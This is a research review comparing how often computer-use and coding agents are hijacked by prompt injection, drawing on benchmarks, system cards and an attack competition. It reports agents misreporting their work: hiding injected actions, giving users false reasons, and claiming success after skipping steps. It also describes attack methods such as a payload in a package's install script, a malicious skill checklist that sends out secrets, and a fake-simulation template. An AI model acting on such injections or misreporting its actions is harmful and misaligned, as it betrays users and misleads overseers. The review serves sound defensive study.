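Tests and diffs make code easier to verify, but they help only after the agent has obeyed the attacker. If a hijacked coding agent adds a line that sends customers' addresses to an outside server, a reviewer can see the line and reject it before anyone runs the program. If a hijacked computer-use agent sends a resignation letter, the letter is gone before anyone reviews the agent's work. Zhu and Cai name two gaps in the protection for code: tests that the agent writes itself can share its mistaken assumptions, and a plausible diff can introduce a weakness outside the tested path. An experiment could give reviewers the finished work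 from hijacked and clean runs of both kinds of agent, and record how many hijacks they find and how many they find in time to prevent the harm.

### Uneven safety training

A model that has learned to refuse in one setting may not refuse in another. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models refused a harmful request in text but carried it out through a tool call in the same interaction. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 79% of the cases where it refused in text (211 of 266), compared with 7.2% for Claude. The tests used harmful requests rather than injections, but they show that refusing in text doesn't guarantee refusing in action, and that the size of the gap depends on the model.

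Researchers disagree about whether safety training covers computer use or coding better. *Beyond Task Completion* observes that training for computer use has centred on finishing tasks, with little practice in recognising risk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public attack competition, suggests that the competition's coding scenarios may have resembled the data that models see in safety training. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) argues the reverse, that browser attacks have had so much attention that training now covers them, while malicious skill files for coding agents have had little.

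Developers' own accounts partly support Saban. Anthropic trains Claude on injections placed in simulated web content, and OpenAI trains its browser agent against the attacks its automated attacker finds. But neither Dziemian and colleagues nor Saban reports examining the training data, and better training coverage could explain a gap in either direction after the fact.

A direct test would train a model on attacks from one surface but not the other, and measure its resistance to both before and after. Researchers without access to the training can still compare the gap across models. A gap caused by training should differ between developers and change between model versions, while one caused by the missing labels in screenshots should appear in every model that reads screenshots.

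### What a coding agent reads and runs

The argument against this expectation is that coding agents have most of the same weaknesses. In a public repository, strangers can open issues and propose changes (pull requests), and NVIDIA found that Cursor's standing instructions told it to consult both. After Cursor refused the command in the issue, NVIDIA's researchers hid a similar one in the installation script of a harmless-looking package. They then proposed a change that added the package to the project, but the proposal itself contained no instruction to download and run an attacker's program. When a user asked Cursor to review the open proposals, it installed the package to test the change, and the script gave the researchers control of the machine.

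Attackers can reach coding agents in many other ways. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, can place attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds AGENTS.md, a file of instructions in the repository that the harness loads automatically. According to *SkillGate* (2026), agents also follow skills as authoritative guidance, and the common ways of installing skills include no security screening. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) hijacked both Codex and Claude Code with instructions planted in their working environment.

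Instruction files such as skills and AGENTS.md are meant to instruct the agent, so an attacker who controls one doesn't have to get the agent to mistake content for an instruction, as an attacker writing on a web page does. Clearly labelling the text as coming from the project's instruction file could even help the attacker.

Shell commands also weaken the contrast between clicks and named operations, because a named shell tool can take a whole program as its argument. For example, a gate that checks a request to install a project's packages can't determine from the request what their installation scripts will do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a gap between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which software can enforce it, and finds it in shells and interpreters as well as in graphical interfaces.

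An unrestricted command can read secrets, access the network, install software and rewrite the project's history, all with the user's privileges. Much of this never shows up in a diff. If the agent uploads a password, for example, no project file changes, so a code reviewer wouldn't see it.

Ordinary engineering work often requires this kind of access. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that engineers at the toll-road company Transurban use coding agents to update dependencies, maintain the code that configures infrastructure, and automate building and deployment. A coding agent's environment is therefore narrow only if someone restricts it, for example by running the agent in a container with a fixed copy of a private repository, no network and no stored credentials. If the same agent runs on a developer's laptop with permission to execute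 commands without asking for approval, it reads text from strangers and can do nearly everything the developer can.

### How often attacks succeed and how much they cost

Whether an agent is easy to attack and whether an attack on it is expensive are different questions. Let n be the number of attacks an agent meets in a year, q the chance that any one of them achieves its goal, and D the average damage when it does. The expected yearly loss is

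n × q × D

In an invented example, a browser agent faces 40 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a success costs $500. A coding agent faces 4 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a success costs $50,000 because the agent has the credentials for the company's servers. The browser agent suffers five times as many successful attacks on average (0.4 a year, compared with 0.08), but its expected annual loss is only $200, compared with $4,000 for the coding agent. If the browser agent is signed in to the company's payroll system, its expected loss could easily be the larger of the two.

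With these figures, either agent could be called riskier. The coding agent has the higher attack success rate (q) and the higher expected loss, but the browser agent is hijacked more often because it encounters more attacks. The number of applications an agent can reach and the chance to undo a change mostly affect D. They may be good reasons to keep an agent off a machine, but they don't make it easier to hijack. A laboratory test that plants its own attacks can compare q, but it can't measure n, which depends on where people use the agent.

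### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, offer a good design for such a test, although their agents used structured tools and saw no screens. They placed an identical attack in either a tool's result or its description, and kept the user's task, the harness and the test of success the same. Moving the attack reversed which model looked safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of their 13 models. A comparison of surfaces therefore has to test the same model on both, and preferably repeat this with several models.

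A comparison between a desktop and a repository can't be as well controlled, because the harness and the available actions have to differ. Using identical wording for the attacks wouldn't be fair either, since a comment that blends into a forum may look out of place in a configuration file. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful tactics were mostly different in each setting. It makes more sense to give the attacker the same number of attempts, the same knowledge of the user's task and the same feedback after a failure in both settings, with freedom to adapt the text to each.

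The attacker's goals also need to be comparable. For example, the goal could be to send a particular file to an outside address, provided both agents can open the file and a script checks whether it arrived. Safeguards should be off for both agents or, if the comparison is between finished products, on for both as shipped. The agent must also be able to do the user's task on each surface, so that an attack that fails because the agent lacks ability isn't counted as evidence of security.

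This expectation can be tested by running the same model against equally persistent attackers with comparable goals in both settings. If the expectation is right, the model will do what the attacker wants more often when it works through a screen than when it works in a code repository.

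## What do tests on both surfaces show?

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic reports using Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to attack the model in a coding environment and on a graphical interface. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) and ideas from human testers. It had up to 200 attempts at each goal.

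With no safeguards, none of Shade's attempts succeeded in the coding test. On the graphical interface, 17.8% of its attempts succeeded, and it achieved 78.6% of its goals at least once within 200 attempts. Both results are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting. If the two tests were otherwise alike, they would show that the expectation was right for this model.

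### A stronger attacker on one side

The computer-use and coding tests differed. In an older version of the computer-use test, 0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger attacker. Anthropic mentions no such change to the coding test. The older attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was also 0%, the same as in the coding test. When Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking, the older attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and achieved 7.14% of its goals within 200 attempts.

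Most of the gap between 0% and 78.6% therefore appeared when the attacker improved against the computer-use agent only. A similarly improved attacker might also break the coding agent, but Anthropic reports no test of this. The computer-use scenarios also made attacks easier. Anthropic describes them as simplified, with injections the agent could always discover, and expects attacks to succeed less often in real deployments.

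The company ran the same tests on two older models, and a separate test in the browser. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The second is the percentage of goals or scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, or one of 10 for the browser. All the figures are from tests without safeguards, and the graphical-interface figures are for the stronger attacker.

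| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 78.6 | 0.29 / 2.06 |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 85.7 | 0.49 / 2.83 |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3 / 10.0 | 28.0 / 78.6 | 6.40 / 18.77 |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7 / 17.5 | 35.4 / 85.7 | 5.06 / 16.20 |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 18.3 / 70.0 | 41.8 / 92.9 | 20.45 / 54.24 |
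| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 31.6 / 87.5 | 19.0 / 92.9 | 16.23 / 49.36 |

Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking is an exception. A single attack attempt was more likely to succeed in coding (31.6%) than on the graphical interface (19.0%), even though the graphical interface test used a stronger attacker.

The result for Opus 4.5 is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because which surface was weaker depended on whether the model used extended thinking. Without it, the older computer-use attacker achieved 28.6% of its goals on the graphical interface, compared with 17.5% for attacks in coding. With it, the figures were 0% on the graphical interface and 10.0% in coding.

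The results in the browser column make it hard to give a single figure for computer-use agents. A browser agent is a computer-use agent, and in this test the model often viewed the pages through screenshots. Yet an attempt against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was about sixty times more likely to succeed on the graphical interface than in the browser. For the browser test, Anthropic used its own attacker and 389 scenarios, and counted only injections that the model viewed. The attacker and the scenarios must account for much of the difference, because the model used screenshots in both tests.

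Anthropic doesn't give the number of goals in the other two tests, but the results suggest 14 for the graphical interface and 40 for coding, because every 200-attempt rate is a multiple of 1/14 in the first and 1/40 in the second. If so, 78.6% on the graphical interface is 11 goals out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 95%. Zero out of 40 in coding is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Chance can't explain the gap between the surfaces, but it could easily explain the difference between 78.6% with extended thinking and 85.7% without it, which is one goal.

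### Why 200 attempts didn't reach every goal

If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 17.8%, whatever the goal, the attacker's chance of at least one success within eight attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 79%

The formula predicts that the attacker's chance of success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be practically certain long before the 200th. Shade needed up to 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, even though it could refine its attacks along the way, which should have made its success rate climb faster than the formula predicts.

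This happened because the successes were concentrated in some of the goals. If there were 14 goals and Shade achieved 11, its average success rate on those 11 was about 23% per attempt. It failed at the other three in all 200 attempts at each. With a success rate of even 1.5% per attempt, Shade would have achieved a goal within 200 attempts about 95% of the time, so its rate on those three was probably lower.

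The older attacker's successes were even more concentrated. It succeeded in 0.29% of its attempts, or about eight times in 200 attempts at each of 14 goals. Only 7.14% of the goals were ever achieved, which is one goal, so all eight successes must have been on that goal. Successes in the coding tests were also concentrated on some of the goals. Against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, Shade would have achieved about 75% of the goals within 200 attempts if every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, but it achieved 17.5%.

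The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of any particular task. For a company that wants an agent to process invoices, it matters whether that task resembles the 11 goals or the other three, and Anthropic doesn't report which goals attackers achieved. The average per attempt also doesn't show whether a model has improved against repeated attempts. On the graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5, but an attacker with 200 tries achieved the same share of goals against both.

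### 272,000 attempts by people

Anthropic tested its own models with an automated attacker. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers had the developers' extra filters turned off where they could.

Each of the 41 scenarios gave the participant a transcript of an agent partway through a job, with one blank to fill in, such as a product review, a comment in a file or an advertisement beside a booking form. The participant's text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, which was always related to the job. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug would insert a backdoor, and an agent sorting email would mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to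 cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls.

Causing the harmful action wasn't enough in most scenarios, because the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked the action, and then a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it gave away the injection. The attack passed only if every grade was above 7. In some scenarios the agent also had to give the user a false reason for what it had done, for example by presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. (Seven scenarios checked only the action and two only the reply.)

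This requirement makes the published rates much lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also passed the test on its reply in about 53% of those, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the reply test in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its overall rate of 0.5% means that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Agents that mentioned the action in their reply had still done the damage, but the user had a chance to notice.

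The results by setting leave out four scenarios from a pilot round:

| Setting | Scenarios, including the pilot | Success rate per attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The tool-use agents worked with structured tools for tasks like shopping, health care and home automation, and read the results as text. They were the easiest to attack, even though they had no screen to misread. Computer-use agents were slightly more vulnerable than coding agents, by a factor of 1.25.

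The narrow intervals make that factor look more certain than it is. They were calculated as if the attempts were independent, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they chose which models and scenarios to attack. If two or three of the eight computer-use scenarios happened to be easy, or a few skilled people preferred them, the rate would change far more than the intervals suggest. The denominator is also unusual because it includes every attempt, even those never submitted for judging, so a setting where people experimented more before submitting would look safer.

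The coding scenarios were also more realistic. Dziemian and colleagues built them from real transcripts and copies of open-source projects, while the computer-use scenarios ran on lightweight web pages made for the competition. They suspect the difference made coding look safer than it would have with equally artificial scenarios, and they plan to use more real transcripts next time.

### Which models the averages contain

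Three of the 13 models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B, can't process images, so they count towards the coding rate but not the computer-use rate. At least two were easy targets. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time overall, and participants attacked DeepSeek V3.1 successfully at least once in every scenario it was tested in. Including these models probably raised the coding average, which would make the gap between coding and computer use look smaller than it is.

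Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite effect, with a success rate of 16.2% in computer use. The width of the confidence interval implies about 38,000 attempts in computer use, of which about 1,200 succeeded. If the 19,600 attempts on Gemini were spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 4,200 of them were in computer use, and nearly 700 of those succeeded. On this rough estimate, the rate for all the other models would be about 1.5%, well below the coding average. The order of the two averages could therefore depend on a single model. This doesn't show that coding was weaker, because the even spread is an assumption and the coding average still includes the three models without vision.

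Comparing the settings within each model would be better. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but they contradict this in the next sentence, where they report rates for Gemini of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The general statement is more likely to be the mistake, because the Gemini figures come with a specific explanation of how they drove up its overall rate.

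The text gives no coding rate for either model, but the overall rates set an upper limit on it. Opus 4.5's rate was 1.1% in computer use, 0.6% in tool use and 0.5% overall. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the model's coding rate must have been at or below about 0.5%. By the same reasoning, Gemini's coding rate must have been below 8.5%. Both models were therefore most vulnerable in computer use and least vulnerable in coding, as expected. They were also the most and least resistant models in the competition, so the pattern isn't confined to weak models, but two models out of ten are too few to show how general it is.

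The competition and Anthropic's tests both included Opus 4.5, so comparing them helps show how much the attacker matters. In coding, the results were similar. Without extended thinking, Shade succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, and the participants in no more than about 0.5%. In computer use, Shade's stronger version succeeded in 35.4% of attempts and the participants in 1.1%. The concealment requirement explains only part of this difference, since adjusting for it at the model's overall rate would raise the participants' 1.1% to about 5%. The remaining gap of about sevenfold comes from the attacker and the scenarios.

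Differences between models were also much larger than differences between settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate was seventeen times that of Opus 4.5, while the highest rate among the three settings was less than twice the lowest. Some attacks did not depend on the setting. One template told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

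### A browser that held and a coding agent that didn't

In June 2026, Saban reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every counted attack in a browser, but malicious skills often succeeded against the same models when they worked as coding agents. Most people expect the models to be more vulnerable in a browser.

For the browser half, Saban built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and wrote the attacks by hand from other researchers' descriptions. Some attacks were polite notices or banners claiming that other users had already complied, and others rewrote the labels on a form. The agents saw a screenshot and the accessibility tree. A detector looked for a planted marker, such as an employee number the agent should never type, and for visits to the attacker's address or unauthorised changes. No attack succeeded in 140 runs of multi-step tasks, so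 the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 2.6%.

The count needs two small corrections. Four of the 140 runs contained no attack, which leaves 136 and hardly changes the interval. Saban also left out a banking task because the benchmark's stored account balance was out of date. In that task, each model stopped early once because a banner claimed that the work was already complete. The outdated balance affects whether the agent gave the right balance, but not whether it obeyed the banner. With the task included, the result is 2 out of 158, or 1.3%. Making an agent stop early is a minor harm, but the benchmark counts it as an attack elsewhere.

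The more serious limitation is that the browser attacker could barely adapt. Saban's automated attacker appended random strings to the handwritten text and kept a string if it worked better than the last. It had five tries at each combination of task and attack, and it failed all 100 times. Since its only feedback was success or failure and it never succeeded, it was in effect trying strings at random. Xiong and colleagues used an attacker that did learn from failed runs, and it succeeded far more often than fixed text. A zero success rate for fixed-text attacks is a useful minimum standard, and Saban presents it that way, warning readers not to cite it as evidence that these agents are safe.

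Some runs also tested very little. In one email task, GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in all ten runs, so an attack that needed the agent to get further could not have worked. However, Sonnet 4.6 still resisted when its standing instructions told it to follow any notice it saw on the page. This is good evidence that its resistance comes from training rather than a careful prompt, at least for attacks written in this style.

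### What the skill attacks measured

In the coding half, a developer makes an ordinary request, such as committing and pushing recent changes. The agent has already loaded a skill file, written by the attacker, that describes how to do this. One attack, which Saban calls "optimized cognitive load", gives the agent an eight-phase checklist for releasing software. The first phase runs a long script that supposedly checks the environment but sends out the project's secrets. Another attack adds a "backup" destination to the project and pushes the code there with the normal tools.

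| Model | Best single method | All methods together |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88.0%) |

Against Sonnet 4.6, the checklist succeeded in all 40 of its runs and the other two methods failed in all 80 of theirs. The average success rate of 33.3% therefore combines one method that always worked with two that never did. One of the two that failed was the backup attack, the most effective method against GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 has one serious weakness among the three methods tested on it, while GPT-5.4 is weak against several of the six tested on it.

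Saban argues that only the surface changed between the two halves, since both used the same models at the same time, and in both the user was innocent and the hostile content came from a third party. The attacker's position was the same, but the model's task was quite different. An agent can ignore a banner on a web page and still finish the job, but it is supposed to follow a skill. To resist the checklist, Sonnet 4.6 would have had to follow seven legitimate phases and notice that one command in the remaining phase was harmful.

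The measurements also differed. In the browser, a program looked for markers and changes. In the coding half, the agent typed commands into a simulated shell that returned scripted output, and a language model judged whether the agent had carried out the harm. Saban checked a 5% sample by hand and agreed with the judge at least 90% of the time. They disagreed mostly about half-finished attacks. Errors of this size can't explain a gap between 0% and 100%. The effort that went into the attacks matters more. The published collection contains 54 numbered skill attacks, some derived from earlier ones, while the browser attacks approximate methods that other researchers had described in prose.

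A fairer comparison would put the injection somewhere in the repository that has no authority, such as a bug report or a code comment, and see whether the agent obeys it. Anthropic's coding test seems to have been closer to this, since the safeguards tested there inspect what the tools return. That would also explain how Claude models from the same generation could score 0% in one coding test and 100% in another. Opus 4.6 ignored hostile text it came across during its work, whereas Sonnet 4.6 obeyed hostile text it received as instructions.

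The skill result still matters to anyone who runs a coding agent, because it shows that an attacker who gets a skill installed can reliably control an up-to-date model without automated search. It doesn't show that coding agents are generally easier to hijack than browser agents, and Saban doesn't claim that such skills are circulating in public collections.

### Do the older results still hold?

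Saban also audited six earlier studies of attacks on computer-use agents, including WASP, RedTeamCUA and the pop-up study, all discussed above. Saban checked whether the tested model was still available, whether the researchers had released their exact attack texts, and whether handwritten imitations worked on newer models.

Saban concluded that four of the six studies combined a retired model with unreleased attack texts, so nobody could reproduce their main figures. The audit's table doesn't clearly support this count. WASP meets both conditions, but two of the other studies used a mix of available and retired models, and Saban states elsewhere that both of RedTeamCUA's models were still available. RedTeamCUA's technique was the only one Saban didn't try on a newer model. Xiong and colleagues did, and got much lower rates. RedTeamCUA's older rates are therefore out of date, but other researchers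 can still use the benchmark.

The audit does support a narrower finding, that five of the six studies did not release their attack texts, although one of the five released the model that generates them. A description such as "a polite request" isn't enough to recreate an attack that a machine optimised over thousands of tries. When an imitation fails on a new model, the audit can't show whether the model has improved or the imitation is worse than the original.

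For VPI-Bench, Saban avoided this problem by using the original web pages. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each went through 25 of the cases, spread over all five platforms. Each model started on the attacker's task in 3 of its 25 runs, which is much lower than the rates of up to 100% that Cao and colleagues had found in older models.

Most of the attacks that still worked were part of an ordinary message. The agents fell for 1 attack in 30 on the three platforms that used pop-ups, but 5 in 20 on email and Messenger. In nearly all of these cases, the agent opened an outside site such as Google Drive to deliver the user's data, but the site required a login and the agent got no further. Neither model ever typed the user's credentials. The login screen did more to stop these attacks than the models did, and a real attacker could avoid it by setting up their own page.

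With so few runs, the difference between pop-ups and messages is uncertain, but it agrees with the older tests, in which agents trusted messages more than other content. The zero in the first half of the study should also be read differently, because the same two models, driven by the same test software, resisted every browser attack in Saban's main count but began carrying out 12% of someone else's. Some browser attacks also succeeded in Anthropic's testing. Saban cites the company's card for Sonnet 4.6, which reports that attacks succeeded in 1.29% of browser scenarios, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5.

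### Newer results

*INFUSE*, from October 2026, helps fill the gap left by the skill attacks, because it hides injections in the material a coding agent meets while it works. Its 40 tasks include debugging, managing files and deploying software, and its 56 attacks try to do things like steal keys, create administrator accounts and corrupt a project's history. The agent sends one shell command per turn inside a sealed container. Across 19 models without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, and in 15.4% when scripts inspected the container. The first figure is higher partly because the judge counted any run in which the injection influenced what the agent did as a success.

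The average includes small and old models such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a poor guide to the agents that companies would buy today. The lowest rate among the 19 models, which also included GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, is more informative. By the judge's scoring, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of runs even against the most resistant model. That is close to the competition's averages for coding and computer use, so Anthropic's 0% for Opus 4.6, which wasn't among the 19, looks like the exception among coding results.

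*INFUSE* also found that models taking more steps to do their ordinary work fell for more attacks (a correlation of about 0.50), but there was no such relationship within a single model. At least for agents in a terminal, this counts against one reason people give for expecting a difference between the surfaces, which is that a longer task in itself makes an agent more likely to obey attackers. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually carried on without obeying it, so a user would seldom learn of the attempt.

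*INFUSE* has no computer-use half, so it can't show which surface is weaker. The tests that do cover more than one surface give these results:

| Test | Models | Weaker surface | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by a wide margin | Only the computer-use attacker was strengthened |
| Anthropic, older attacker, extended thinking | Opus 4.6 | Neither (0% on both) | The attacker may have been too weak to tell |
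| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 10 of them in computer use | Computer use, slightly | Eight scenarios, and a large effect from one model |
| Saban | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Coding, by a wide margin | The coding agent received the attack as its instructions |

Two of the tests found large differences between the surfaces, but in opposite directions, and in each case the attacker had a clear advantage on the surface that did worse. The difference was smallest in the competition, where attackers had the most similar conditions on both surfaces. This suggests that the surface matters less than the attacker's skill and how much authority the attacker's text has, although none of these tests varied those factors one at a time.

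The best evidence on the models that companies can buy now comes from July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, both in coding and in computer and browser use. If that holds for coding alone, Opus 4.8 can't have scored 0% there, because that score leaves no room for improvement. In that case, either Opus 4.8 resisted injection in coding less well than Opus 4.6 had in February, or Anthropic had by then made the coding test harder too.

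## What can go wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

An agent can do damage even when nobody attacks it. It may misread the screen or the request, carry out an innocent request that turns out to harm someone, or go beyond what the user allowed in order to finish the task. A filter that looks for injected commands can't catch these failures, because they don't involve any.

### Misreading the screen or the request

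Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a train time, and an advertisement opens over the timetable. The model correctly chooses to close the advertisement and requests a click on the small X in the corner. Its coordinates are off by a few pixels, so the click lands on the advertisement itself and opens a page offering a free travel program. The model now has to recognize from the next screenshot that it has left the timetable. If it instead treats the download button as part of the task and clicks it, it puts unknown software on the user's machine.

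*RiOSWorld*, a 2025 benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues, reports that agents often click on a pop-up while trying to close it. They ran agents built on ten models through 492 risky tasks on a virtual desktop and scored each run twice. For "intention", GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it was heading toward the harm. For "completion", scripts checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether a click had landed on the pop-up or a harmful file had arrived in a certain folder. One unsafe step was enough to fail a run on either score. On average, the agents failed on intention in 84.93% of runs and on completion in 59.64%.

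Scoring intention and completion separately shows how often an agent avoided harm only because it was clumsy. On the pop-up tasks, GPT-4.1 failed on intention 96% of the time but completed the harm only 14% of the time. Clumsiness can also cause harm. On the same tasks, Llama 3.2 90B completed the harm more often (72.0%) than it failed on intention (66.3%), so in some runs it did the harmful thing without having set out to.

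Neither average measures how often an ordinary errand goes wrong, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk and made it easier to trigger in some of them. In 238 of the tasks, the risk comes from the user's own request, which is sometimes malicious. Many of the others contain phishing or similar traps. The results are also dated, since newer versions have replaced the tested models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

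Even an agent that reads the screen correctly can misinterpret a request. If a user writes "delete the old report" and the folder contains two old reports, the agent should ask which one. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses 90 desktop tasks to test for "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a task regardless of its context. Guessing at an ambiguous request is one form of this.

An agent's own report may not reveal its mistakes. *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents* (Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano, 2026), a short student abstract from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, tested two agents with full control of a Mac and one confined to a browser. The two with full control completed only 28% to 38% of their tasks and often misinterpreted commands. Agents in the study also often reported success after skipping required steps.

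### Innocent requests with harmful results

A colleague emails an office worker to ask her to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The worker tells her agent to handle the request and reply when it is done. The agent follows a link in the email to the spa's website. The client record shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been told to avoid water above 38 °C. Another page lists the session as taking place in a hot tub at 40 °C. The agent fills in the form, confirms the booking and replies that everything is arranged.

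Every page in this example is truthful, and the agent can only see the problem by combining the record with the session page. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 scenarios of this kind, built from 150 conflicts. Each has a harmless version in which one fact differs, such as a pool at 32 °C, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The website logs whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking, so the main results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

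*SEAM* appeared in November 2026 and covers current models. The table gives some of its results as percentages of runs.

| Model and setting | Did the harm, facts only on screens | Did the harm after the user stated it | Finished the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
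| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 37.8 | 3.4 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 51.9 | 2.1 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |

The Claude and GPT models almost never did the harm, but they also left many harmless tasks unfinished. Opus 5.5 stopped without confirming in 20.9% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort looks very safe at 0.2%, but it mostly looped until it ran out of steps. The other models in the table finished nearly all the harmless tasks, so general incompetence doesn't explain their harmful bookings.

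These models had the relevant knowledge. When the user's instruction stated the conflict in one sentence, the DeepSeek model's rate fell from 51.9% to 2.1%. The general-purpose models also opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs. With thinking switched on, they often identified the conflict in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, another build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the conflict into its reasoning before it confirmed, but it rarely told the user.

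Warnings were also much less effective on the screen than in the user's instruction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without thinking caused the harm in 7.6% of runs when the user stated the danger, but in 58.3% when the same sentence was in the colleague's email. The training that makes models put the user's words first may also make them discount truthful warnings on the screen, but this is a guess. Zhou and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model nearly always ignored spending limits shown only on the screen, so the weakness extends beyond safety.

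*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 handwritten desktop tasks with harmless instructions, such as forwarding a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials. The agent fails a task if, in at least one of three runs, it causes a harm the researchers had specified. Entering personal information on a phishing site counts as a failure, but just opening the site doesn't. GPT-4o judged 250 of the tasks and agreed closely with human experts. The researchers judged the other 50, which used pop-ups, by where the agent clicked.

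Most of the agents failed more than 90% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 48.0%. Ding and colleagues didn't test the newer Claude models that have replaced both, so the figures don't apply to what a company would buy today.

The figures are also higher than the chance of harm in a single run, because a task counts as failed if any of its three runs causes harm. Opus 4.5 did harm in all three runs of 89 tasks, and in one or two runs of about 55 others. Its failure rate per run was therefore between about 36% and 42%, compared with the published 48.0%.

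Only part of OS-Blind covers agents that nobody attacks. It includes 64 phishing tasks and 50 with misleading pop-ups, and some of the others involve malicious scripts. The 25 tasks on leaking data are closer to the subject of this section. Sonnet 4.5 failed 92% of them, and Opus 4.5 failed 44%.

The records of the runs show that in the code injection tasks, both Claude models trusted a project's README file and ran its setup script without checking what was in it. In a harassment task, Opus 4.5 read an abusive message and forwarded it anyway. It also recognised a site as a betting platform and still wrote a guide to trading there. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model's training covers writing harmful content but not passing it on or helping someone else use it.

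When the Claude models did refuse, they almost always did so at the first step, before most of the evidence had appeared. In *SEAM*, the agents that stopped did so later, about half of them at the booking form. They may have stopped later because a *SEAM* errand gives an agent no reason to refuse at the start.

Splitting the work between models made the results worse. In a multi-agent system, one model plans the job in small steps and another carries them out on the screen. Sonnet 4.5's failure rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when it carried out steps planned by GPT-5. The change of planner explains little of the increase, because the rate was still about 91% in a multi-agent system with Sonnet 4.5 in both roles.

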